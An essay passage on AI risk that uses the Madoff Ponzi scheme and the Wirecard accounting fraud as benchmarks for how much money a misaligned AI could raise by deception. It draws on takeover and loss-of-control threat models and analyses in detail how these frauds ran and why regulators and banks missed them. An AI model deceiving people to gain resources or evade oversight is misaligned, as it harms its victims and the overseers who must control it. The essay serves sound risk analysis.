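# Large financial frauds as benchmarks for how much money an AI could obtain by deception

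## Why compare an AI with a fraudster, and what to measure

Financial fraud is taking money by deception. The victim hands money over, or leaves it in someone's care, because the fraudster has made them believe something false. A few frauds in recent decades involved billions of dollars, and courts, regulators and journalists have documented them in detail.

Those records are also useful for studying the risks of advanced AI. Some researchers in that field suppose that a system could gain money, computing power or other assets that its overseers did not grant it, which they call resource acquisition. Deception is one obvious way to get money. It is hard to work out from first principles how much an AI could get this way, and nobody can safely run the experiment at full scale. Human frauds come close to such an experiment, and a benchmark case is a human fraud used to estimate what an AI of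 comparable skill might do.

### The place of money in scenarios of misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. By this argument, a misaligned system may seek resources even if it does not value wealth for its own sake. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis and credited the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on superintelligence, illustrates it with drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel.

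Bostrom's 2012 paper hardly mentions money. The resources he had in mind were matter, energy and computation, which a very advanced system could turn into computers, backups and defences. He made an exception for an agent that has no easy way to acquire resources or turn them into something useful, which may find the effort not worthwhile. Deceiving people takes time and attracts attention, so the exception could apply to fraud. Critics go further and argue that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to seek resources. They and Bostrom disagree about whether a system would try to acquire resources, whereas fraud cases can only help show how much it could get if it tried.

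Money has a clearer role in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control, and two of them yield money. The AI could earn money for the takeover through economic productivity, and it could steal money and hardware by hacking. The summary lists social manipulation, another of the six, as a way to win support and escape human control, but an AI could also use that skill to defraud people of their savings.

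Under Bostrom's strict definition, a system has a "superpower" in a field only if its ability there substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The best human fraudster is a very low benchmark for such a system. The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded humanity's rise, and Davis replied that the much larger increase before it had no such effect. This seems hard to settle in the abstract, but fraud cases provide some evidence because they show what skilled deceivers obtained and where skill stopped helping them.

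The fullest list of what money would do for a misaligned system comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which draws in part on Bostrom's superpowers. A system could buy or rent computing power, and with it run more copies of itself, run faster or train new systems. It could pay people to work for it, including people willing to do illegal work. As ways of getting money in the first place he names stealing, investing, selling goods and services, and gaining influence over the wealthy. He gives no estimate of the sum. It depends, he writes, on the system's starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. (His argument does contain a figure of $1 trillion, but that is a rough threshold for the damage such systems might do, and has nothing to do with their takings.)

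Carlsmith also expects some attempts to fail early. In his example of an easy correction, a laboratory notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 8* made a related point about another reader's hypothetical trading AI, which gathers a large share of the world's wealth. He said the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than put up with that. The reply is flippant but has some merit, because money works only as long as banks, exchanges and sellers choose to honour it.

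By 2026 the idea had appeared in the official literature, but not in any detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, discusses it under loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and some think it implausible. It would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The report's table of seven relevant capabilities, which is only a selection, includes deception and persuasion but not getting money. The report instead lists initiating financial transactions and opening accounts online among the permissions a deployer may give a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published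 in August, does include "autonomously earning or seizing financial and computing resources" as a capability.

Neither document quantifies this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. A threat model with a step such as "the system raises money by fraud" needs some idea of how much the fraud could plausibly bring in, how long it would last and what would stop it. Past frauds can provide a first estimate of each.

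### What a benchmark case can show

A benchmark case shows that a given sum could be obtained by deception in a real economy, with working banks, auditors, police and suspicious customers. A single documented case is enough to show that lies alone can bring in a billion dollars, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence.

An AI would not necessarily obtain the same sum. A human fraudster begins with a legal identity, a face, a bank account and often decades of reputation, all of which are part of what Carlsmith calls the starting position. An AI system might have none of these. In February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass identity verification to get access to cloud computing. Banks and exchanges must also obtain proof of identity from their customers (a check known as know-your-customer, or KYC). A fraud that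 depended on the fraudster's standing among friends is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI without that standing could obtain.

The largest known fraud is only the largest that a person has committed and been caught for, so it doesn't cap what an AI could obtain. Carlsmith notes that copies of one system might coordinate and share information much better than groups of people do, so a fraud that needs a thousand patient correspondents might be easier for such a system. He also warns against assuming that a system that is "better than human" is "arbitrarily capable". Records of human fraud are most informative about systems near the human level, and become less informative the further a system exceeds it.

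Famous fraud cases are a biased sample in two ways. Every documented fraud is one that somebody exposed, so the sample leaves out any that ended quietly or are still running, which also skews conclusions about how frauds come to light. The famous cases are also the extreme ones. For each fraudster who took billions, others tried and got little. The largest frauds are therefore evidence of how much a fraudster can take, but estimating how likely that is would require data on the failures as well.

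Defences also change. Carlsmith expects serious incidents with AI to lead to new rules and practices, and large frauds can have the same effect. If regulators or banks have fixed a weakness that someone exploited in 2008, the sum obtained then may be out of reach today. New payment systems may also have created other weaknesses, so a past sum may overstate or understate what someone could obtain now.

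### Kinds of fraud

The cases fall into four kinds, which differ in why the victim parts with the money.

- In a Ponzi scheme, the fraudster pays earlier investors their supposed returns out of later investors' deposits. Bernard Madoff's is the best-known example.
- In an accounting fraud, false accounts lead lenders and shareholders to finance a company that they would otherwise refuse, as happened with the German payments company Wirecard.
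- Misappropriation is the secret use of money that its owners entrusted for another purpose. The customers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for instance, had deposited money there in order to trade.
- In payment by false instruction, a message that seems to come from a supplier or a manager leads a company to pay the wrong account. The forged invoices sent to Google and Facebook belong here, and investigators call the email version business email compromise.

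Real schemes mix these. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia run relationship investment scams, in which a stranger builds trust by message and then steers the victim to a false investment. The victim may see an invented balance, much as in a Ponzi scheme, but sends the money because they trust what a stranger has told them.

A fraudster needs someone with authority over the money to agree to something, such as a deposit, a loan or a payment, whereas a hacker who breaks into a bank's systems and moves money needs only to defeat the security of a computer system. Even in misappropriation, the customer agreed to the deposit, though not to how it was then used. If an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password and then makes the transfer himself, the loss is better counted as hacking, because nobody agreed to the payment. The distinction matters because an AI system might be good at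 one and bad at the other. Carlsmith also lists hacking separately from persuasion and deception. Past frauds are evidence of how easily people and institutions are deceived, but not of how much a system could steal by breaking into computers.

### Four measures of money

People often describe a fraud by one large number, which may refer to any of four quantities. Claimed value is the scheme's worth according to the fraudster's own statements or accounts, such as the balances on false statements or a share price based on false accounts. Gross inflow is all the money victims handed over, including money later returned to them or paid to other victims. Net loss is the money handed over by victims who lost money, minus what they were paid back before the collapse. Free cash is the money the fraudster could spend at a given moment on anything other than keeping the fraud going.

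An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A fraudster persuades 100 people to deposit $10,000 each. He pays $600,000 back to them as "returns", and the latest statements show balances of $2 million in total. Working out all four figures takes some assumptions:

- The balances are what the investors supposedly still own after the payments.
- Everyone received the same amount, $6,000.
- The deposits earned nothing, and no money came in from elsewhere.
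- The fraudster has spent $100,000 on rent and salaries to keep up appearances.
- He holds back another $200,000 for the withdrawals he expects before new deposits arrive.

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value | total of the balances on the statements | $2,000,000 |
| Gross inflow | 100 × $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Net loss | $1,000,000 − $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Free cash | $400,000 − $100,000 − $200,000 | $100,000 |

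A newspaper could accurately call this a $2 million fraud, but the fraudster can spend only $100,000. That amount, shown in the last row, is the relevant measure for an AI system that needs to pay for computing power.

These figures depend on how the payouts are distributed and whether investors reinvest them. Suppose that 40 investors had received $15,000 each and the other 60 nothing. The fraudster would have the same amount of cash, but net loss would rise to $600,000, because it includes only the 60 who lost money and leaves out the $200,000 gained by the other 40. If instead all the investors had put their $600,000 of "returns" back into the scheme, gross inflow would be $1.6 million, although they never had more than $1 million at stake. Reinvestment can inflate gross inflow considerably in long-running schemes.

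Free cash depends on what the fraudster plans to do next. If he plans to disappear tomorrow, he doesn't need the reserve and can take all $300,000 left in the account, but only once. If he stays, he risks a run, in which investors ask to withdraw more cash than he has. In the example, he has $300,000 against the $2 million shown on investors' statements, so he fails as soon as they ask for more than 15 percent of that total.

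The relationship between the measures also depends on the kind of fraud. In an accounting fraud, much of the claimed value may be a share price, and when the price collapses, shareholders lose wealth that the fraudsters never held. Lenders provide real money, but it goes to the company, which may spend it on wages and on covering genuine losses. In payment by false instruction, there may be no false balance, so claimed value hardly applies. Gross inflow and net loss are then nearly equal, and free cash depends on how much the fraudster can move before a bank freezes the account. Misappropriation can leave a lot of free cash for a while, because customers who think their deposits are safe have no reason to withdraw them.

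### How much, how long, and what exposed it

For each fraud, we need to know how much money it brought in, how long it lasted, and what exposed it. We should report the amount using all four measures where the records allow. Often they do not, because court documents may establish what victims lost but not what the fraudster could have spent on a particular day.

Duration matters because ten million dollars obtained in a week would support very different plans from the same sum obtained over twenty years. An AI system that has to keep paying for rented computers needs a steady income more than a windfall. A fraud's starting date is often disputed, since some frauds began as honest businesses and the first lie may have left no trace.

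The event that ends a fraud is different from the weakness that made it fragile. A run can end a scheme in days, but only because the money was already missing. An independent confirmation could have revealed the same gap years earlier. This is a check made directly with a third party, such as a bank, rather than through papers the suspect supplies. A fraud that ended in a run may therefore have lasted so long because nobody made that check, and not only because the fraudster was skilled.

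## Madoff's Ponzi scheme

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. His New York firm, Madoff Securities, had been a registered securities dealer since about 1960. It had a real business as a market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns the small difference between the two prices. The firm also managed money for clients, and that business was the fraud. The FBI arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008. He pleaded guilty three months later, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

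Much of what we know about the scheme's cash comes from a settlement between prosecutors and Madoff's bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *JPMorgan Chase Bank, N.A* (2014) includes a statement of facts, which the bank accepted as true, about the accounts that handled almost all of the scheme's money from 1986 onwards. It gives the balance on several dates, so we can compare what Madoff had with what he claimed to have.

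### How the scheme worked

Madoff told clients that he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He said he bought shares in large American companies and limited both gains and losses with options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a price fixed in advance. He would buy the right to sell if the market fell, and cover the cost by selling other people the right to buy if it rose. Between trades, he would keep the money in Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The strategy is real and should give somewhat smoother returns than the stock market, but it still loses money when shares fall.

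Madoff hardly ever reported a loss. A 2001 article in *Barron's*, which the U.S. Department of Justice cites, reported that his returns had averaged 15 percent a year for more than a decade and that some of the largest funds he ran had never had a losing year. One of JPMorgan's richest private clients had statements showing gains even through the stock market crash of October 1987. In 2007 an employee on the bank's London derivatives desk tried to reproduce the returns from market prices and couldn't. He took some comfort from two separate Madoff funds reporting nearly the same results, although both sets came from Madoff.

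The firm made almost none of the promised investments. Clients' money went into the JPMorgan accounts, and the firm paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. Madoff admitted that he had sent out false statements and lied to regulators. He had also wired money between New York and his London affiliate to make it look as if he was trading.

The firm's structure made the fraud easier to hide. Normally an investment manager chooses the investments, a separate broker carries out the trades, and a custodian, usually a bank, holds the assets. If the manager invents a trade, the other two will have no record of it. Madoff's firm did all three jobs. When JPMorgan finally reported him to the British authorities in October 2008, it listed this arrangement and his small, unknown auditor among its concerns. The bank's head of due diligence had joked that somebody should visit the auditor's office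 to check that it was a real accounting firm.

Much of the money reached Madoff through feeder funds, which collected money from their own investors and passed it to him. On one day in January 2007, his main account received $757 million, nearly all from such funds. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (2012) that investors had filed more than 16,000 claims after the firm collapsed, about two-thirds of them from people who had invested through a fund or similar vehicle and had no account with Madoff.

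Feeder funds found investors for Madoff, and their reputations made him seem more trustworthy. Large accounting firms had approved the funds' accounts for 2007, which could reassure an investor who had never heard of Madoff's auditor. The fund managers had little idea what he was doing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a JPMorgan analyst who spoke to them in 2008 found some "almost scared of Madoff" and unwilling to ask him difficult questions. Madoff could reach tens of thousands of savers by satisfying only a much smaller number of intermediaries, who made money as long as the returns continued.

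### The people inside the firm

Later prosecutions showed that Madoff had accomplices, although he had told the FBI that he acted alone. Ten people, including Madoff, pleaded guilty, and a Manhattan jury convicted five of his former employees in March 2014.

| Role | People | Part in the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | Madoff won the clients' trust and dealt with regulators |
| Chief deputy | 1 | Frank DiPascali ran the client business from day to day |
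| Account managers | 2 | Recorded invented trades in clients' accounts |
| Programmers | 2 | Wrote software that produced false records |
| Trader | 1 | Supplied past prices for use in invented trades |
| Operations, accounts and payroll staff | 5 | Falsified the firm's books and other internal records |
| Head of compliance | 1 | Madoff's brother Peter signed false compliance documents |
| Outside accountants | 2 | One approved the firm's accounts without a proper audit; the other helped falsify client records |

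Peter Madoff and the auditor, David Friehling, admitted crimes but denied knowing that the business was a Ponzi scheme, and the five defendants at the trial said that Madoff had deceived them too. So the number who understood the whole scheme may have been well below fifteen. Most of the others did clerical work, keeping thousands of invented accounts consistent with each other and with real market prices.

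### When it began

When he pleaded guilty, Madoff told the court that the fraud had begun in the early 1990s. David Kugel, the trader in the table, later testified that he had supplied prices for invented trades from the early 1970s. The U.S. Department of Justice sided with Kugel and dates the scheme to "at least as early as the 1970s". Picard, the lawyer who liquidated the firm, wrote only that the scheme "spanned decades" (*A Message from SIPA Trustee Irving H. Picard*).

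The scheme therefore lasted about 17 years by Madoff's account and more than 30 by the prosecutors'. The private client's statements, which showed gains through the 1987 crash, are some evidence for the earlier start date, though steady gains alone don't prove that the trades were false.

### How much money there was

When the scheme collapsed, the statements of more than 4,000 client accounts showed a total claimed value of about $65 billion. Headlines usually give this figure, but most of it was invented profit rather than money clients had paid in.

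Gross inflow is harder to establish. The main account received about $150 billion between 1986 and 2008, almost all of it from investors, but the U.S. Department of Justice also describes circular payments that must have inflated the total. For years, Madoff and a rich private client sent tens of millions of dollars back and forth almost every day, which made Madoff's balance look larger and earned him extra interest. In December 2001 alone, these transactions came to about $6.8 billion. At that pace, they would total $150 billion in less than two years with no new money coming in. The true gross inflow was probably far smaller, so I would not use the $150 billion to measure how much Madoff persuaded people to hand over.

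Estimates of net loss are closer together. GAO puts the principal lost by customers who filed claims at $17.3 billion, while Picard gives a figure of about $20 billion. Part of the gap may arise because claims can grow during a liquidation. When a fund returned money it had withdrawn, the trustee sometimes recognised a larger claim in exchange. The Maxam fund, for example, paid back $97.8 million and received a claim of more than $276 million, although its net loss was about $215 million.

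Madoff had much less cash than any of these numbers suggest. The main account's balance rose well above $1 billion only from about 2005, when the fraud was at least a decade old. It peaked at approximately $5.6 billion in August 2008, but withdrawals used up 96 percent of that over the next four months, leaving $234 million when the FBI arrested him. He could therefore have spent very little of the $5.6 billion without bringing the collapse forward.

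Madoff used clients' cash to pay other clients' withdrawals, prop up his failing market-making business, and enrich himself and his inner circle, according to Fortune (2018). The recoveries suggest that other clients got the largest share. By 2018, Picard's team had raised $13.3 billion, mostly by suing customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited. GAO found that more had been withdrawn than deposited in 60 percent of individuals' accounts and half of institutions' accounts.

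By 21 August 2026 the trustee had recovered, or reached agreements to recover, about $15.5 billion, according to his office's website (Madoff Recovery Initiative, 2026). One pair of feeder funds agreed to pay $860 million. The estates of Madoff's two sons and one son's widow gave up just over $23 million, which the trustee shared with the government. The trustee's seventeen distributions total about 73 cents for every dollar of allowed claims. Customers have also received advances from the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), an industry-financed body that protects customers of failed brokers. Including those advances, they had received nearly $15.4 billion by February, according to the Madoff Recovery Initiative's *Seventeenth Pro Rata Interim Distribution of Recovered Funds to Madoff Claims Holders* (2026). SIPC pays the legal costs separately, so they do not reduce these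 payments (SIPC, 2026).

The Justice Department ran a second fund, which made its last payment at the end of 2024. Sherwood News reported that the fund paid over $4.3 billion to 40,930 victims in 127 countries. The number of victims is many times the number of accounts at the firm, so most of them must have invested indirectly. According to PYMNTS's *Madoff Victim Fund Makes Final Distribution, With 94% of Fraud Losses Recovered*, the department estimated that victims had by then recovered nearly 94 percent of their losses.

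Some of the 94 percent came from third parties rather than from stolen money that Madoff still held. The government had planned to pass on to victims the $1.7 billion forfeited in a settlement by JPMorgan, a solvent bank with a reputation to protect. Much of the rest came from customers and funds that had withdrawn cash before the fraud collapsed and could be sued for it. Some of those suits have failed, including $6 billion of recovery claims by feeder funds that the US Supreme Court declined to revive, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Madoff Feeder Funds' Clawback Appeal*.

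### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

A simple model shows how a scheme can run for decades with so little cash. Suppose clients deposit $1 billion a year and the fraudster promises a return of 10 percent. Each year clients withdraw 8 percent of the balances on their statements. The deposits earn nothing, and we assume at first that the fraudster takes nothing for himself.

Call the claimed balances B and the cash C, both in billions of dollars, and let t be the time in years. Claimed balances grow by the new deposits and the invented return, and shrink by the withdrawals:

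dB/dt = 1 + 0.10B − 0.08B = 1 + 0.02B

Cash grows only by the deposits, and the withdrawals reduce it:

dC/dt = 1 − 0.08B

If both start at zero, the solutions are

B = 50(e^(0.02t) − 1)

C = 5t − 200(e^(0.02t) − 1)

| Year | Claimed balances ($bn) | Withdrawals per year ($bn) | Cash ($bn) | Cash as a share of claimed balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 75% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 52% |
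| 11.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 46% |
| 15 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 24.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 7% |
| 21.5 | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 0% |

For the first eleven years, deposits exceed withdrawals, so the cash grows. It peaks at about $5.8 billion, when withdrawals reach $1 billion a year. This is close to Madoff's own peak, but only by coincidence. Afterwards the fraudster pays out more than he takes in, and the cash runs out about 21.5 years after the scheme began, when the statements show $27 billion.

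A run can end the scheme much sooner. At the peak, the fraudster fails if clients ask for more than 46 percent of their supposed balances at once, but by year 20 a demand for 7 percent is enough. If instead new deposits stopped at the peak and existing clients kept withdrawing at the usual rate, the cash would last another five and a half years.

A client takes about eleven years to withdraw as much as they deposited. If each deposit came from a different client, everyone who joined in roughly the first ten years has withdrawn more than they deposited when the scheme collapses, and everyone who joined later has withdrawn less. The later clients lose a combined $5.8 billion, all of which went to earlier clients. So a scheme with claimed balances of $27 billion and gross inflow of $21.5 billion can leave a net loss of only $5.8 billion and bring the fraudster nothing.

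If he took $100 million a year from the beginning, the scheme would end after about 19.6 years, nearly two years sooner than if he took nothing. He would receive just under $2 billion in total, a small fraction of the amount shown on the statements.

The example is a special case of a model by Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*. His equation for the cash S in a fund is

dS/dt = r_n S + s(t) − W(t)

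where r_n is the return the fund really earns, s(t) is the flow of new deposits and W(t) is withdrawals. He allows an initial deposit and lets new deposits grow at a constant rate. The withdrawals depend on the promised return, however badly the real investments do. My example has no initial deposit, no growth in new deposits and no real return.

Whether the fund collapses depends largely on whether new deposits grow faster than the promised return. If they do, and the initial deposit is not too large, the fund in theory never runs out of cash. But at 10 percent growth a year, annual deposits must be roughly twenty times larger after thirty years, and a fraudster will eventually run short of new clients. If deposits grow more slowly than the promised return, and clients withdraw at a rate below the gap between the promised and real returns, the fund always collapses. The example falls into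 this category because its deposits grow at 8 percent and the promised return is 10 percent. Small withdrawals help the fraudster early on but let the claimed balances grow, so later withdrawals are larger. Artzrouni found cases in which a scheme with slow growth survives, but they require the manager to put in so much of his own money that Artzrouni called them philanthropic.

A low promised return makes a scheme last longer. In the example, raising the promised return from 10 to 20 percent while clients still withdraw 8 percent shortens the scheme's life from 21.5 years to about 13.5. Charles Ponzi promised to double investors' money in 90 days. He took in about $10 million in seven months in 1919 and 1920, and by the end he was collecting $200,000 a day. Artzrouni calculated that if deposits had stayed at that level, Ponzi would have run out of cash about nine months later. Madoff promised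 much less, and his modest, steady returns kept withdrawals manageable and made the scheme look respectable.

### The warnings

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, had many chances to stop Madoff. After the collapse, H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, whose office investigates the agency itself, reviewed about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people. He told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). In response, the SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's client business, but none of them exposed the fraud.

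The first complaint, in 1992, concerned an investment company that offered supposedly "100%" safe investments with high and steady returns. SEC staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and learned that the company placed all its money with Madoff. They made sure its customers got their money back, but seem not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid them with other clients' money. They also asked Madoff for records from the Depository Trust Company, the central depository for American securities, instead of asking the depository itself. Kotz thought a direct request would have had an excellent chance of exposing the scheme that year. The company claimed to have already made consistent returns through Madoff for many years, which is another reason to doubt that he began cheating only in the 1990s.

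The most detailed warnings came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst who sent the SEC versions of the same complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He argued that nobody could earn such consistent returns from Madoff's strategy, and that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options. Staff at another investment firm had made a similar calculation in emails that SEC examiners found in 2004. They concluded that the options exchanges did too little business for Madoff's supposed trades, and that it was inconceivable he had found private partners for them. Both analyses relied on information available outside Madoff's firm, so the fraud was detectable without a confession or a leaked document.

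The other complaints came from a respected hedge fund manager in 2003, an anonymous investor in 2005 who had withdrawn more than $5 million, and a "concerned citizen" in 2006. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, each unaware of the other until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it was requesting. Both focused on whether he was front-running, or trading ahead of his customers' orders, and neither seriously examined whether he was trading at all. One team drafted a request for independent trading data but didn't send it because reviewing the response would take too long. The other team contacted a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The institution replied that there had been no activity in his account during the period, but the official who received the reply did not follow up.

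Markopolos's 2005 complaint led to an SEC investigation. In May 2006, Madoff testified that his trades cleared through the Depository Trust Company and gave his account number. According to Insurance Journal, he later said he had thought it was "game over" and was astonished when nobody checked. The SEC never verified his trading with an independent third party, though one phone call or letter might have ended the fraud two and a half years earlier.

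Corruption does not seem to explain the SEC's failure to uncover the scheme. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* reported no evidence that improper connections with Madoff or his family had influenced the staff's work. It instead described inexperienced teams that made narrow plans and accepted implausible answers. Madoff's standing may have helped him, since he had served on SEC advisory committees and industry panels.

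Private institutions were suspicious too, and some acted, mainly to protect themselves. In about 1996 one bank investigated Madoff's circular payments, found no legitimate purpose for them, closed his account and reported him to the authorities. JPMorgan knew about the payments and let them continue. In 2007 its investment bankers wanted to sell more products linked to Madoff's returns, which would have raised the bank's exposure to about $1.14 billion. The chief risk officer refused to approve that much without a direct inspection of Madoff's firm, which Madoff would not allow, and wrote that "we don't do $1 bio [billion] trust me deals". He later approved a limit of $250 million. Meanwhile JPMorgan continued to run the accounts that held the scheme's cash.

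JPMorgan's records could have shown that the money was not going into shares. Its monitoring software flagged the main account in January 2007 and July 2008. Both times the investigators tried to open the bank's identity and background file on Madoff Securities, got an error message, looked at the firm's website and closed the alert. The banker responsible for the relationship until early 2008 thought the account held perhaps tens of millions of dollars and was used for rent and other routine expenses.

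People at each institution also relied on the others for reassurance. A feeder fund told JPMorgan that occasional official audits of Madoff reassured it, though it appeared not to have seen the findings. A compliance officer at the bank read two sceptical articles from 2001 and reasoned that regulators must have already looked into their claims. The SEC's examinations therefore did some harm beyond missing the fraud, because outsiders could take Madoff's survival as evidence that he was honest.

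### The withdrawals of 2008

The scheme eventually ran out of cash. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and investors wanted to hold less risk and more cash, so JPMorgan's senior managers ordered cuts in the bank's hedge fund investments that month. An analyst looked closely at Madoff only when the bank was deciding which investments to sell. On 16 October he wrote a long memo explaining that neither the bank nor the feeder funds could confirm that the assets existed.

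By then, the balance of the main account had dropped from $5.6 billion in August to $3.7 billion. It was about $3 billion on 29 October, when JPMorgan reported its suspicions in Britain but not in the United States. Clients withdrew almost $2.5 billion more over the next five business days, leaving about $550 million. On 4 November alone, Madoff paid $1.3 billion to two groups of feeder funds in which JPMorgan had invested. The bank had asked those funds in October to return about $276 million of its own money, so its suspicions probably accounted for only a modest part of the outflow.

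About $5.4 billion in cash left between August and December, net of any new deposits, which is only 8 percent of the $65 billion on the final statements. In the worked example, a scheme becomes this fragile about two years before it would run out of money anyway, although Madoff's deposits and withdrawals were surely less regular. He could no longer meet his clients' requests, and in December he told senior employees that "it's all just one big lie", the Lincoln Daily News reported.

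## Wirecard's invented revenue

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, collected card payments made in shops and on websites and passed the money to the merchants for a fee. Much of its business came from pornography and gambling sites, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. Markus Braun ran the company from 2002, and in 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies. On 18 June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion was missing from accounts in Asia, and a week later it collapsed.

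Prosecutors allege that Wirecard was losing money and that its managers invented profits so that banks would keep lending to it. Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022, and the court has not yet reached a verdict. Everyone at the trial accepts that there was enormous fraud at Wirecard, but they disagree about who committed it and whether the missing money ever existed.

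Wirecard was much less exposed to a run than Madoff, who had to find cash whenever his clients asked for it. Wirecard's shareholders could only sell their shares to other investors, and its lenders had agreed to wait for repayment. Its weakness was that someone could check whether the cash it claimed to have existed.

### Why false profit needs false cash

In a company's accounts, everything it owns must equal what it owes to others plus what belongs to its shareholders. A profit increases the shareholders' part, so something the company owns must increase by the same amount. An invented profit never turns into money, as a real one usually does eventually, so the fraudster has to invent an asset to match it.

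At first, that asset can be an unpaid bill. But auditors ask why the customer hasn't paid, and writing off the bill as a bad debt would cancel the profit. The simplest solution is to claim that the customer has paid, but then the company must also claim to have the money in an account.

Suppose a company starts with €100 million in cash and no debt. Each year its real business takes in €50 million and costs €70 million, so it loses €20 million. Its managers add €40 million of invented profit and report a profit of €20 million.

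| End of year | Real cash (€m) | Invented cash (€m) | Cash in the accounts (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 160 |

Without outside funding, the company would run out of real cash after five years. At the end of year 3, it has €40 million left and is losing €20 million a year. It asks a bank for a loan of €150 million. The bank would be very unlikely to lend if it knew the company's real position, but it sees accounts that show steady profits, no debt and more than €150 million in cash, so it agrees.

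The loan raises real cash to €190 million, which covers another nine and a half years of losses if we ignore interest. By then the invented cash has grown to €500 million. The bank loses the €150 million it lent, but the €500 million never existed. The amount missing from the accounts is therefore a poor estimate of what the victims lost or what the fraudsters could spend.

The bank might still ask why a company with so much cash needs a loan. Wirecard could cite its arrangements with its partners in Asia as the reason.

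### The partners and the trustee

finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026) reports that most of the allegedly fictitious business went through Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. Wirecard said these three partner firms handled card payments in Asia for merchants it had referred to them.

The accounting firm KPMG examined the arrangement for Wirecard's supervisory board. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), Wirecard counted the merchants' fees as its own revenue and the partners' commissions as a cost, and the partners owed it the difference. Wirecard had also promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when a card payment had to be reversed, and it provided cash as security. Most of what the partners owed therefore went, on paper, into accounts that a trustee managed. This explained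 why the cash was outside Wirecard's own accounts and why Wirecard could not spend it instead of borrowing.

Between 2016 and 2018 the partners supposedly paid about €1 billion into the trustee accounts. KPMG could verify only a separate €85 million, which had arrived at Wirecard's own bank. So for about 92 percent of the partners' supposed payments, the evidence came from the trustee. Each quarter the trustee confirmed a total balance, and Wirecard entered the change in that balance as a single sum, with no record of individual payments.

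Wirecard reported the trustee money as cash and told the *Financial Times* that it could use the money at any time. KPMG doubted this. Withdrawing the money would have brought a penalty, and in 2016 Wirecard would also have needed the partner's consent.

Wirecard's profits depended on the partners far more than outsiders knew. In April 2019 the *Financial Times* published figures for 2016 from an internal spreadsheet. According to these, the three partners brought in just over half of the group's revenue but contributed €290 million of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or 95 percent of the total. The rest of Wirecard earned only about €15 million, and would probably have made a loss after interest, tax and depreciation. One partner's €4.2 billion of payments apparently earned Wirecard more than the nearly €58 billion of other payments it handled that year.

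### The loans and bonds

Banks and bond investors supplied most of the money that prosecutors say Wirecard obtained by fraud:

- **Bank loans:** In 2018 a group of banks agreed to a credit line of €1.75 billion. Banks had provided €1.7 billion of credit by the time of the collapse, according to DW's *Wirecard ex-CEO Braun charged with fraud* (2022).
- **Convertible bond:** In September 2019 an affiliate of the Japanese investment group SoftBank paid €900 million for a bond that it could exchange for Wirecard shares.
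- **Ordinary bond:** Also in September 2019, other investors bought a five-year bond for €500 million.

These add up to €3.1 billion, close to the roughly €3 billion in damage that prosecutors allege. Investors bought the bonds even though the *Financial Times* had published warnings about the three partners several months earlier.

Wirecard spent much of the money on keeping the business running. Michael Jaffé, the lawyer handling the insolvency, testified that the company had "burned" €1.1 billion over the years, according to Vindobona's *Wirecard Scandal* (2025). Other money went to the partners and their associates. In 2018 Wirecard gave two of the partners unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million, officially for advances to merchants. KPMG received no list of the merchants who had received the money and saw no evidence that Wirecard had properly assessed the partners'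 finances. A parliamentary question published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2021) mentions reported loans by Wirecard's bank to Senjo and another business partner, Ocap, despite their poor credit.

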